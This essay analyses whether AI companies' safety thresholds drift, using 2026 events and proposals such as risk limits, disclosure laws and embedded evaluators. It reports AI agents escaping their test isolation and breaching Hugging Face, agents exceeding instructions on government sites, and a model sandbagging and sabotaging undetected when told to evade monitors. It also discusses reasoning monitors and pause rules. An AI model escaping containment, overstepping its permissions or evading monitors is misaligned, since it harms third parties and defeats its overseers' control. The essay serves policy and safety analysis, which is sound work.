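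Familiarity may have played a part in some smaller changes. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and that tests in one area had not been designed to provide the required sixfold safety margin. It judged that both lapses posed minimal risk, and the new version of its framework extended the interval to six months and removed the fixed margin. The company had broken its rules without anything going wrong, then changed them so that similar conduct would comply. That is close to the pattern at NASA, though Anthropic reported the lapses publicly and had a plausible reason for the change, since the short interval had led to rushed tests.

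In the same version, Anthropic decided that the early signs of self-copying that would once have triggered ASL-3 should only prompt further testing. It said it no longer thought abilities at that level called for such strong safeguards, but its summary of the changes cites no measurements. The change could therefore reflect either a better understanding of the risk or growing comfort with it.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know what people inside the companies were thinking. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing the public accounts of employees who resigned, such as Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo, both formerly of OpenAI. They write that several of these accounts describe standards slipping as successive releases caused no visible harm. People who leave in protest don't represent staff as a whole, but they may have heard arguments that companies would never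 put in a published policy.

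## The OpenAI agent incident of July 2026 and the calls to slow down

By early 2026 the leading AI companies had made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals did, and Anthropic had dropped its general promise to pause. An incident that July pushed the industry toward caution. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, AI agents escaped their isolated environment and, without being told to, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

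Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but it did not know whose agent it was. Five days later, OpenAI said its own models were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. Descriptions of this kind made people more careful in Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin's work. OpenAI might instead have treated the incident as harmless, since the agents had obtained some private data but did little economic damage. But the incident would have been hard to play down, because Hugging Face had already made it public.

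### Missed signs and new rules

In late May, about six weeks before the break-in, one of OpenAI's teams noticed an agent reaching the internet without permission. In early July, security staff repaired an internal system that agents had disrupted, and the tests resumed. The leaders handling the repair did not realise what the agents had been doing. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs.

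This resembles what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, since one part of the company had information that another part needed. It is weaker evidence of habituation, because OpenAI's account does not suggest that staff had come to see escaping agents as normal. Pressure may also have contributed. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the New York Times reported that executives had ignored staff concerns about the models' cybersecurity months earlier and asked for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks.

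OpenAI had also protected its internal tests less well than its products. It had software that monitored models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI now requires such monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, its leading model that summer, uses tools in reinforcement learning or in tests. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, and training rewards the attempts that score well.) The company also promised stronger isolation and clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

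If the system raises its most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects the responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The people who want to continue have to prove that nothing is wrong, unlike on the night before the *Challenger* launch. Outsiders can't enforce the rule, but it at least gives tired or busy staff a default that does not depend on how alarmed they feel.

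### What OpenAI paused in August

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that OpenAI had rated an unreleased model, Astra, as a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, the level at which the company's Preparedness Framework calls for a halt. The order of events in OpenAI's own documents conflicts with the natural inference that this rating caused the two-week pause.

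The two-week pause that followed the Hugging Face incident covered reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release, including some of Astra's training. On 7 August, OpenAI separately decided that Astra, which had not been involved in the incident, might be Critical. OpenAI delayed the model's release and told the White House, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. The formal rating came only on 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

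OpenAI held back its largest reinforcement learning run for longer. On 26 August it wrote that the run was still on hold while staff used smaller experiments to check the safeguards and gather evidence that the models behaved as intended. Two days later it restarted a large run for future versions of Astra, apparently the same one. OpenAI's announcements do not give the hold's start date, but it first detected the agents' activity on 19 July, so if the incident prompted the hold, the hold lasted less than six weeks. OpenAI wrote new safety and security requirements for the training environment, judged for itself whether the run met them, and says that work resumed after they were in place.

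Whether this complied with the framework depends on how strictly one reads it. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. After 7 August OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra under tighter controls. If a model that may be Critical counts as Critical, OpenAI should have stopped all this work until it had specified the safeguards. If only the formal rating counts, it had its safeguards ready in time. Some of the experts Fortune consulted in July thought the models behind the break-in might already have been Critical.

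The framework is voluntary, although EU law has required leading developers to adopt a policy of this kind since August 2025. OpenAI said in August that it would rewrite the framework. Revising a policy just as a model reaches its top threshold invites suspicion, especially after Anthropic removed a research threshold that its models were approaching. But OpenAI applied the existing threshold to Astra before releasing it.

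The company gave reporters mixed accounts of its motives. According to Forlini, it said the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". But Outlook Business' *OpenAI has strengthened isolation and network controls after the Hugging Face incident* quotes OpenAI's head of research, Mia Glaese, as saying that everything the company was doing was meant to prevent a similar incident. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was clearer about the pause. He said in Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) that the breach had forced the company to stop training and was the first he had felt "viscerally".

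### From an employees' letter to a White House accord

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, AI company employees published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories included senior executives. The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for slowing automated AI development. It did not ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*), and the signatories did not promise to slow their own work. OpenAI endorsed the effort in a company statement, reprinted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, but placed the need to slow down "at some point in the future".

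The heads of four leading companies went further on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, though he specified that this did not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside each company, then coordinating among companies in democracies, and eventually reaching agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed only to the evaluators, who would have access similar to an employee's.

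Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, replied within an hour that "Dario is right". Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, treats the statements as a possible turning point. But the replies he quotes contain no date or specific limit on the pace of development, so they include no commitment that a company could break or a regulator could enforce.

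On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Each agreed to adopt strong internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to assess them, and set up a board committee to review the auditor's reports. Duball adds that the controls should monitor what models can do and stop them from hacking. None of these steps limits how fast a company may develop AI.

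President Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but no one announced a way to enforce it. He said he would appoint someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law, but Trump promised the same day not to restrict AI development. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking some of the steps or had already promised to. A company could therefore keep much of the agreement without changing anything.

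### Delays and releases

Conduct is better evidence of a changed tolerance than these statements are, because delays cost money.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Held back | Went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning, and its largest run for longer | Smaller-scale training |
| 28 August | OpenAI | Some small experimental runs | Large run restarted |
| By 2 September | Anthropic | Some advanced training, temporarily | |
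| 3 September | OpenAI | Advanced hacking abilities, except for a few testers | GPT-6 Astra |
| 25–26 September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | |
| 28 September | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | |
| November | OpenAI and Anthropic | | GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 |
| 30 November | Anthropic | Its next model, for six weeks | |

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after rating it Critical. It had evidence that Astra was safer than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a set of requests meant to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident, in which a model could try to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task. Without the usual safeguards, Sol tried in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. OpenAI did not state the number of tests alongside these results, so readers can't use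 the rule of three to work out how high Astra's true rate might be.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage without being detected. This weakens one of the protections OpenAI had strengthened after July, though the company also found that Astra was less likely to break safety restrictions. OpenAI measured all this before the release, but its announcements don't specify what results would have stopped it from releasing the model.

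OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, less than four weeks later, is the strongest sign that it had become stricter. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quoted its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence had also contributed to the July incident, when agents kept trying riskier methods on tasks that seemed impossible. OpenAI had learned from that failure and then gave up a release over a related fault. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* confirms the decision.

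The second training pause is harder to interpret. On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that during the summer its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites, and in one case had reposted public information elsewhere on the internet. Hours after this disclosure, the company said it had paused training for the second time in three months. The incidents happened before OpenAI had finished strengthening its safeguards, so they do not show that the strengthened safeguards failed. The timing suggests that publicity may have contributed to the decision. OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*), which leaves the company to judge when that condition is met.

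By November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was publishing results for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The release does not show when the paused training resumed, because OpenAI may have trained much of the model earlier.

In mid-August, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But by 2 September it had revealed a temporary pause in some training. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) linked the pause to concern about attacks by rogue agents.

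Anthropic also kept, at least in part, the one firm promise it made on 12 September. In October it announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had employee-like access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations, keeping the right to redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*, 2026). These arrangements let the evaluators tell the public about a problem but don't let them stop a release.

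### Other reasons for the change of tone

The models had become more dangerous, which could explain much of the change even if people were willing to accept as much risk as before. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's terms, perceived risk rose, and the weight *b* may have stayed the same. The employees' letter was mainly about automated AI research, which was also Amodei's first reason for slowing down. He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second reason was the Hugging Face incident. He feared that in six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

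The companies also had reason to expect regulation. In June, before the incident, a Democratic congressman was preparing a bill to require testing of the most advanced models, according to Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?*. By August, lawmakers were promoting an "AI Kill Switch" bill, and Meta had disclosed that one of its own models had hacked an outside system (Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026)). On 4 September, in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws urged the companies to slow down together. Congressional elections were due in November. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose.

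David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, made a harsher version of this argument. He challenged OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they did not, their statements were a bid for "regulatory capture" or an election-season stunt. Both have since held back a model, which partly meets his challenge. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that would require the leading developers to admit outside evaluators. Supporting a law that would bind OpenAI itself is some evidence of sincerity, but large companies can also afford to comply with such rules more easily than small ones.

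A slowdown that applied to everyone would be commercially attractive. Amodei wrote that coordination would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That is a reason for suspicion, but someone who sincerely fears the risk and believes that rivals will overtake any company that stops alone would also want a coordinated slowdown. The need for investment makes companies' motives harder still to judge. Altman delayed OpenAI's stock market listing, saying that it had too much safety work to do, while the company reportedly sought at least $30 billion in private funding. On the day of the White House accord, OpenAI also announced products designed to be more persistent and independent, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

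Some of the proposals predated the September alarm. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing a body to test models before release, which Rubio-Licht traces to an essay Hassabis published in July. The alarm may have made such plans easier to announce.

Critics mostly object that the companies still decide for themselves whether they are safe enough. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators can find faults but can't change a company's behaviour unless someone requires the company to fix those faults. Senator Chris Van Hollen, who had asked OpenAI to reconsider releasing GPT-6 Astra, welcomed the decision to withhold GPT-6.1. But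 he wrote that without mandatory standards, the public was "just trusting the AI giants to do the right thing" (post reprinted in lamplighter, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Rollout of New Model over Safety Concerns*).

Courts may provide some enforcement that does not depend on these promises. Duball reports that OpenAI faces a class action under a California computer fraud law over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs argue that the company can't excuse itself by saying its agents acted autonomously.

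## Ways to keep a safety threshold from moving

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back models in the second half of 2026, and each decided for itself when it was safe to resume. A company that decides this for itself can loosen its thresholds once concern fades or a rival pulls ahead. Researchers, legislators and the companies have proposed ways to make this harder. Some proposals are meant to help people who have stopped noticing a danger, and others to help people who see it but fear the consequences of acting alone.

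### Numerical limits

AI companies could state the risk they accept as a number, as aviation regulators do. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung proposed this in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). Their risk thresholds combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Most company frameworks instead use capability thresholds, which describe something a model can do, such as helping to make a biological weapon, without stating how likely a disaster would then be.

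Suppose that releasing a model would add 0.01 percentage points to the yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected harm is 0.0001 × 10,000, or one death a year. If the company's limit were half a death a year, it would have to halve the added probability with better safeguards before release.

A one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people also comes to one expected death, but many regulators set separate limits for accidents that kill many people at once. These limits vary widely by industry and country. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion.

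Some industries use two limits. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and as broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between such limits, operators typically have to keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. They cannot use cost to justify a risk above the upper limit.

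Setting a threshold before testing stops a company from moving it afterwards, but does little good if the company can choose which risks to count. US rocket regulators once limited the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast to 30 in a million each, then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. Without a combined limit, a company could split one danger into ten scenarios, keep each just below a limit meant for the whole, and run almost ten times the intended risk.

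The choice of baseline also matters. Where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues would usually limit the marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to the baseline. They warn that if the baseline includes models that rivals are expected to release, each company may act recklessly because it expects the others to.

Their main reservation is that nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. There have been few incidents to learn from, and researchers don't understand well why models fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about who might attack. One remedy is to divide a biological attack into stages, such as having the idea, acquiring the material and releasing it, and ask different people to estimate the probability of each. That makes it harder for one person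 to steer the answer, but the errors multiply. If five estimates are each half the true value, their product is 32 times too low (2⁵). A limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. NASA's managers put the Shuttle's risk of failure at 1 in 100,000 and were reassured by that estimate.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and basing decisions on capability thresholds until risk estimates improve. A risk estimate above the limit might require a company to notify its board or a regulator, rather than automatically stop the work.

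In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed five company frameworks, the latest from March 2025, and found that none stated how much risk the company would accept after applying its safeguards. They argue that uncertainty doesn't excuse this omission, because sound engineering requires a number, even if it is a guess, and a statement of how uncertain it is.

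The three wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they believe that building superintelligence with today's understanding would most likely end in disaster. They expect honest figures to make the companies look reckless. Someone who disagrees with them about the danger could still use the figures to check whether a company's threshold has moved. If a company puts the yearly chance of a catastrophe at 1% one year and 3% the next, and releases its models both times, people can ask why it now accepts more risk. They couldn't see that change if the company had called the risk "low" in both years.

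### What the law requires when a company changes its rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains its thresholds for catastrophic risk. A company that makes a "material modification" to its framework must publish the new version and a justification for the change within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

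Under SB 53, a company may lower a threshold as long as it discloses the change and gives a reason. It may not ignore a threshold that is still in its framework, but if a model is about to cross one, the company can rewrite the framework first.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 went further than SB 53. It would have barred companies from deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", regardless of their own policies. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to California's. It is due to take effect in January 2027 and, like SB 53, requires companies to publish and justify material changes to their policies, but does not forbid them to lower a threshold.

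The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers of general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign it must send each new version of their framework to the EU's AI Office within five business days, with a changelog describing "how and why the Framework has been updated". They must also justify their criteria for acceptable risk, and may proceed with a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

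The company decides this using criteria it wrote, so the Code does not prevent it from loosening them either. But the AI Office can challenge the justification, and the AI Act lets the European Commission order a company to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. Of the three, the European rules come closest to stopping a threshold from falling, although officials would have to intervene each time.

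Disclosure is most useful against drift that nobody has noticed, because someone at the company has to write down a reason and outsiders can check whether any measurement supports it. Disclosure helps much less when a company openly blames its rivals, as Anthropic did in February 2026. Punishing companies for breaking promises but not for rewriting them also encourages vague promises. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic has published a separate framework to meet its legal obligations, so a change to its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy may not fall under these rules.

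Courts could hold companies to a standard they did not write. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, point out that American judges decide negligence by which precautions are reasonable, even if hardly anyone in the industry takes them. In a 1932 case, a tugboat's owner breached its duty of care because the tug had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly sailed without one, but a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. By the same reasoning, AI companies could still be liable if they all lowered a safeguard.

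Liability works less well for the worst risks, because courts usually act after the harm and a catastrophe could cost more than any company can pay. US nuclear law caps what operators owe for an accident. Kierans and colleagues suggest offering AI developers a similar cap in return for certified safety practices, which would give them a financial reason to keep careful records. But following certified procedures can also become routine. Kierans and colleagues cite research that found serious safety problems had persisted in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, despite formal compliance.

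### Evaluators inside the companies

A published policy reveals little about how a company applies it. Outside evaluators who work inside the company can see more, and they may notice risks that the staff have grown used to. Amodei models this arrangement on bank supervisors who work inside banks.

Anthropic can make narrow redactions to the reports by the six METR staff but can't veto them. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each covers an agreed part of the company's work and publishes independently, subject to redactions and requests for delay.

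Such access could counter the structural secrecy that Vaughan found at NASA. An evaluator who could talk to several teams at OpenAI might have connected the early signs of the Hugging Face incident.

METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). One of the thresholds in Anthropic's July policy is a doubling of the pace of progress. METR and Anthropic may define the pace differently, but Anthropic would find it harder to redefine that threshold quietly now that an outsider has published a figure so close to it.

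The weak point of external evaluation is the evaluators' independence. Barkett and colleagues recommend evaluators who can get access without the developer's cooperation, are funded from elsewhere, and can publish their own findings. Their model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents independently of both the airlines and the aviation regulator. METR has considerable freedom to publish, but it works inside Anthropic with Anthropic's permission. Evaluators who spend years alongside a company's staff may also come to share their view of what is normal, as the FAA seems to have done with Boeing. Rotating evaluators would reduce that danger, but it would also remove people who know the systems well.

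Evaluators also need someone to act on what they find. Miranda Bogen told Rubio-Licht that evaluation needs agreed measurement standards, clear responsibilities and a duty to repair faults to avoid becoming "a checkbox exercise". The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) identifies a similar gap in a proposal for mandatory testing by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not block a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so an understaffed agency would provide little protection.

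In July, Hassabis proposed an industry testing body modelled on the one that regulates American stockbrokers. Elon Musk wants leading American and Chinese companies to test one another's models before release. Competitors would be motivated to look hard for faults, but they would also benefit from delaying a rival or learning its methods, so someone neutral would have to judge the results.

### Fresh evidence for each model

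Barkett and colleagues want companies to treat earlier releases as "precedent rather than proof" and to require separate evidence of safety for each more capable generation. This directly addresses habituation, because a clean record with weaker models can't reveal a failure that only a stronger model can cause.

One suggestion is to start with a pre-mortem, in which staff imagine that a release has ended in disaster and work out which decisions could have led there. This brings assumptions about tolerable risk into the open while the company can still change its plans. Anyone who objects to the release should get a written answer, and the objection should also go to someone outside the line of managers under pressure to launch. The safety team needs the authority to delay a release, and those managers should not be able to overrule it.

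European regulators reasoned similarly when they kept two pilots in the cockpit, because the evidence did not show that one pilot would be as safe. AI companies reason this way only in some cases. Until version 3.0, Anthropic's policy required such evidence for models able to replace a junior researcher. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories prove that their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold.

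The difficulty is deciding what counts as proof. Collman, Rogero and Brewer stress that tests show the least a model can do, since users may later find better ways to draw out its abilities. A model might also perform badly on purpose. They criticise companies for assuming that a model is below a threshold because it scored below it in tests.

Getting enough evidence is also a problem. As with the Shuttle, ruling out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure, and each new model needs its own 300,000 if earlier results don't apply to it. A company can automate that many tests of whether an agent deletes files it should have left alone, but it can't run that many realistic trials of a model helping someone to start a pandemic.

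If a company can't produce the required proof, it has to stop or accept weaker evidence, and competition pushes it towards the latter. Anthropic was in roughly this position, with inconclusive biology tests, when it gave up its general promise to pause.

Discarding all earlier evidence would also be wasteful. Results from last month's model are useful for judging a version with one small change, but much less useful for judging a model trained in a new way to work unsupervised for days. A sensible rule would let a company reuse old results only after it explained what had changed and why the results should still hold.

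### Limits that bind competitors together

A company may have good estimates, honest evaluators and a strict burden of proof, and still relax its safeguards because a rival has. The usual remedy is to bind all companies to the same safeguards. Amodei wrote in November 2026 that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post, sets out the five parts of Amodei's plan, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

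- Companies would assess a model's risks whenever they begin training it or using it internally, as well as at release, and would disclose serious incidents.
- The government or licensed testers would test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies.
- Companies would wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
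- Capability thresholds would block the training or deployment of models whose safety and security had not improved to match.

The last two limit speed as well as particular dangers. They address the worry that AI will improve itself faster than people can check it.

Amodei wants federal law mainly to set a minimum that states can exceed. He also wrote that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points but considers even Anthropic's idea of good safety practice "woefully inadequate".

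Anthropic has adopted a weaker version of the waiting period on its own. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research to make future models more capable, though its safety and security teams can still use it. Its pause in general releases is due to last until its classifiers get better at detecting misuse. It is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic could reverse them without breaking a promise.

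Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait almost laughably short. He had earlier compared AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, and he likens Amodei's offer to slowing to 85. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and dangerously powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would total 84 days, and six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. These totals are upper limits on the delay, because researchers could keep working with older models during the waits.

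The gap between 14 days and 60 days fits Amodei's argument that a company can't slow down much by itself. It also fits the suspicion that Anthropic asks lawmakers to require more than it is willing to do itself. If Congress passed a long waiting period and Anthropic then lobbied to shorten it, that would suggest the suspicion was right.

David Sacks called the November plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning that a large company is shaping the rules to suit itself. VandeHei and Allen quote his argument that big laboratories with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses making many small custom models cannot. In October he had objected to a draft bill from Anthropic that would treat any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as a frontier model. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026),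 he thought this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley.

He has a point about the fixed figure, because more companies will reach 10²⁵ operations as computing gets cheaper, even though their models may be far behind the best. But legislators can exempt small companies without giving up the rest of the plan. Anthropic (2026) published a framework in June that used the same figure but covered only developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending (Quartz, 2026). Exemptions also have a drawback, since safety advocates worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

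Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei called for a slower one. The November plan partly addresses his objection because it would let the government block training, but Anthropic is still helping to write the rules. The Next Web reported that the October draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that wording.

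A rule can favour a large company and still reduce risk, so the accusation of regulatory capture does not show that Amodei's plan is a bad one. But it is a reason for legislators to have someone else choose the thresholds, and to check whether each requirement reduces risk or only adds paperwork that a rival can't afford.

National borders are a harder problem because an American law would not bind Chinese developers. Parekh reports Amodei's view that US laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them. If Chinese companies kept going at full speed, two 90-day waits could use up a six-month lead. Amodei would tighten export controls on China to protect the lead while seeking an agreement on safety. If the controls failed and no agreement followed, Congress would feel the same pressure that companies now feel to loosen the limits.

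Common limits can also loosen for everyone at once, leaving no stricter competitor to make the change look bad. This is still hypothetical in the United States. VandeHei and Allen noted on 2 December that Congress had passed no new law in the eleven weeks since Amodei first called for a slowdown.

### When a threshold should change

Early thresholds are often wrong. If regulators had kept twin-engine aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, airlines would have had to fly longer routes for decades after engines became reliable enough to make the rule unnecessary. Williams and Freund think that company frameworks need to evolve as AI does, and that the industry should not settle on one approach too early. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it stopped specifying safeguards several levels ahead, a practice it called "overly rigid". People also give less attention to a rule they consider pointless,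 as programmers did when they clicked through permission prompts.

A fixed threshold can also be too lax. Anthropic's 2025 policy left out highly persuasive models because the company did not think it understood them well enough to make commitments. If nobody could revise a policy's list of dangers, the policy would never cover a danger that was missed when the list was written.

Whether a change in a safety threshold reflects learning or drift depends mostly on how the change happens. The clearest safeguard is to write down in advance what evidence would justify a looser rule. A company might promise to stop requiring human approval for a type of command once an automated check had caught 3,000 dangerous examples in a row that were chosen by an outside tester. By the rule of three, that would rule out a miss rate above about 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence.

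The promise must also limit the number of attempts. If the true miss rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of passing the check would be about 5%. But if the company could make slight adjustments that didn't lower the miss rate and try again with new examples, the chance of at least one pass in ten attempts would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Publishing the failed attempts would let outsiders judge how much the final pass depended on luck.

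The cases suggest three further rules. A company could apply a looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to train, so that nobody changes a limit to let an imminent launch go ahead. Anthropic narrowed its security requirements eight days before it first had to meet them. The company should compare each proposed change with the original threshold as well as the latest version, because small changes can add up to a large one. The rule should also state which results would bring the old limit back, much as aviation regulators can shorten a twin-engine aircraft's permitted distance if its engines start failing more often.

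Staff could be allowed to strengthen a safeguard immediately but need an outsider's approval to weaken it. Mistakes would then tend to be on the side of caution. But a needless restriction may keep a medical or security tool from people who need it, so even an emergency limit should have a review date.

For the most severe risks, perhaps no one can specify a test whose results would justify loosening the threshold. A company that loosens it anyway can at least record that it had no such evidence and state its real reason, such as competition, customer demand or cost. Later decision-makers would then know that the company gave up the old limit without evidence that it was unnecessary.
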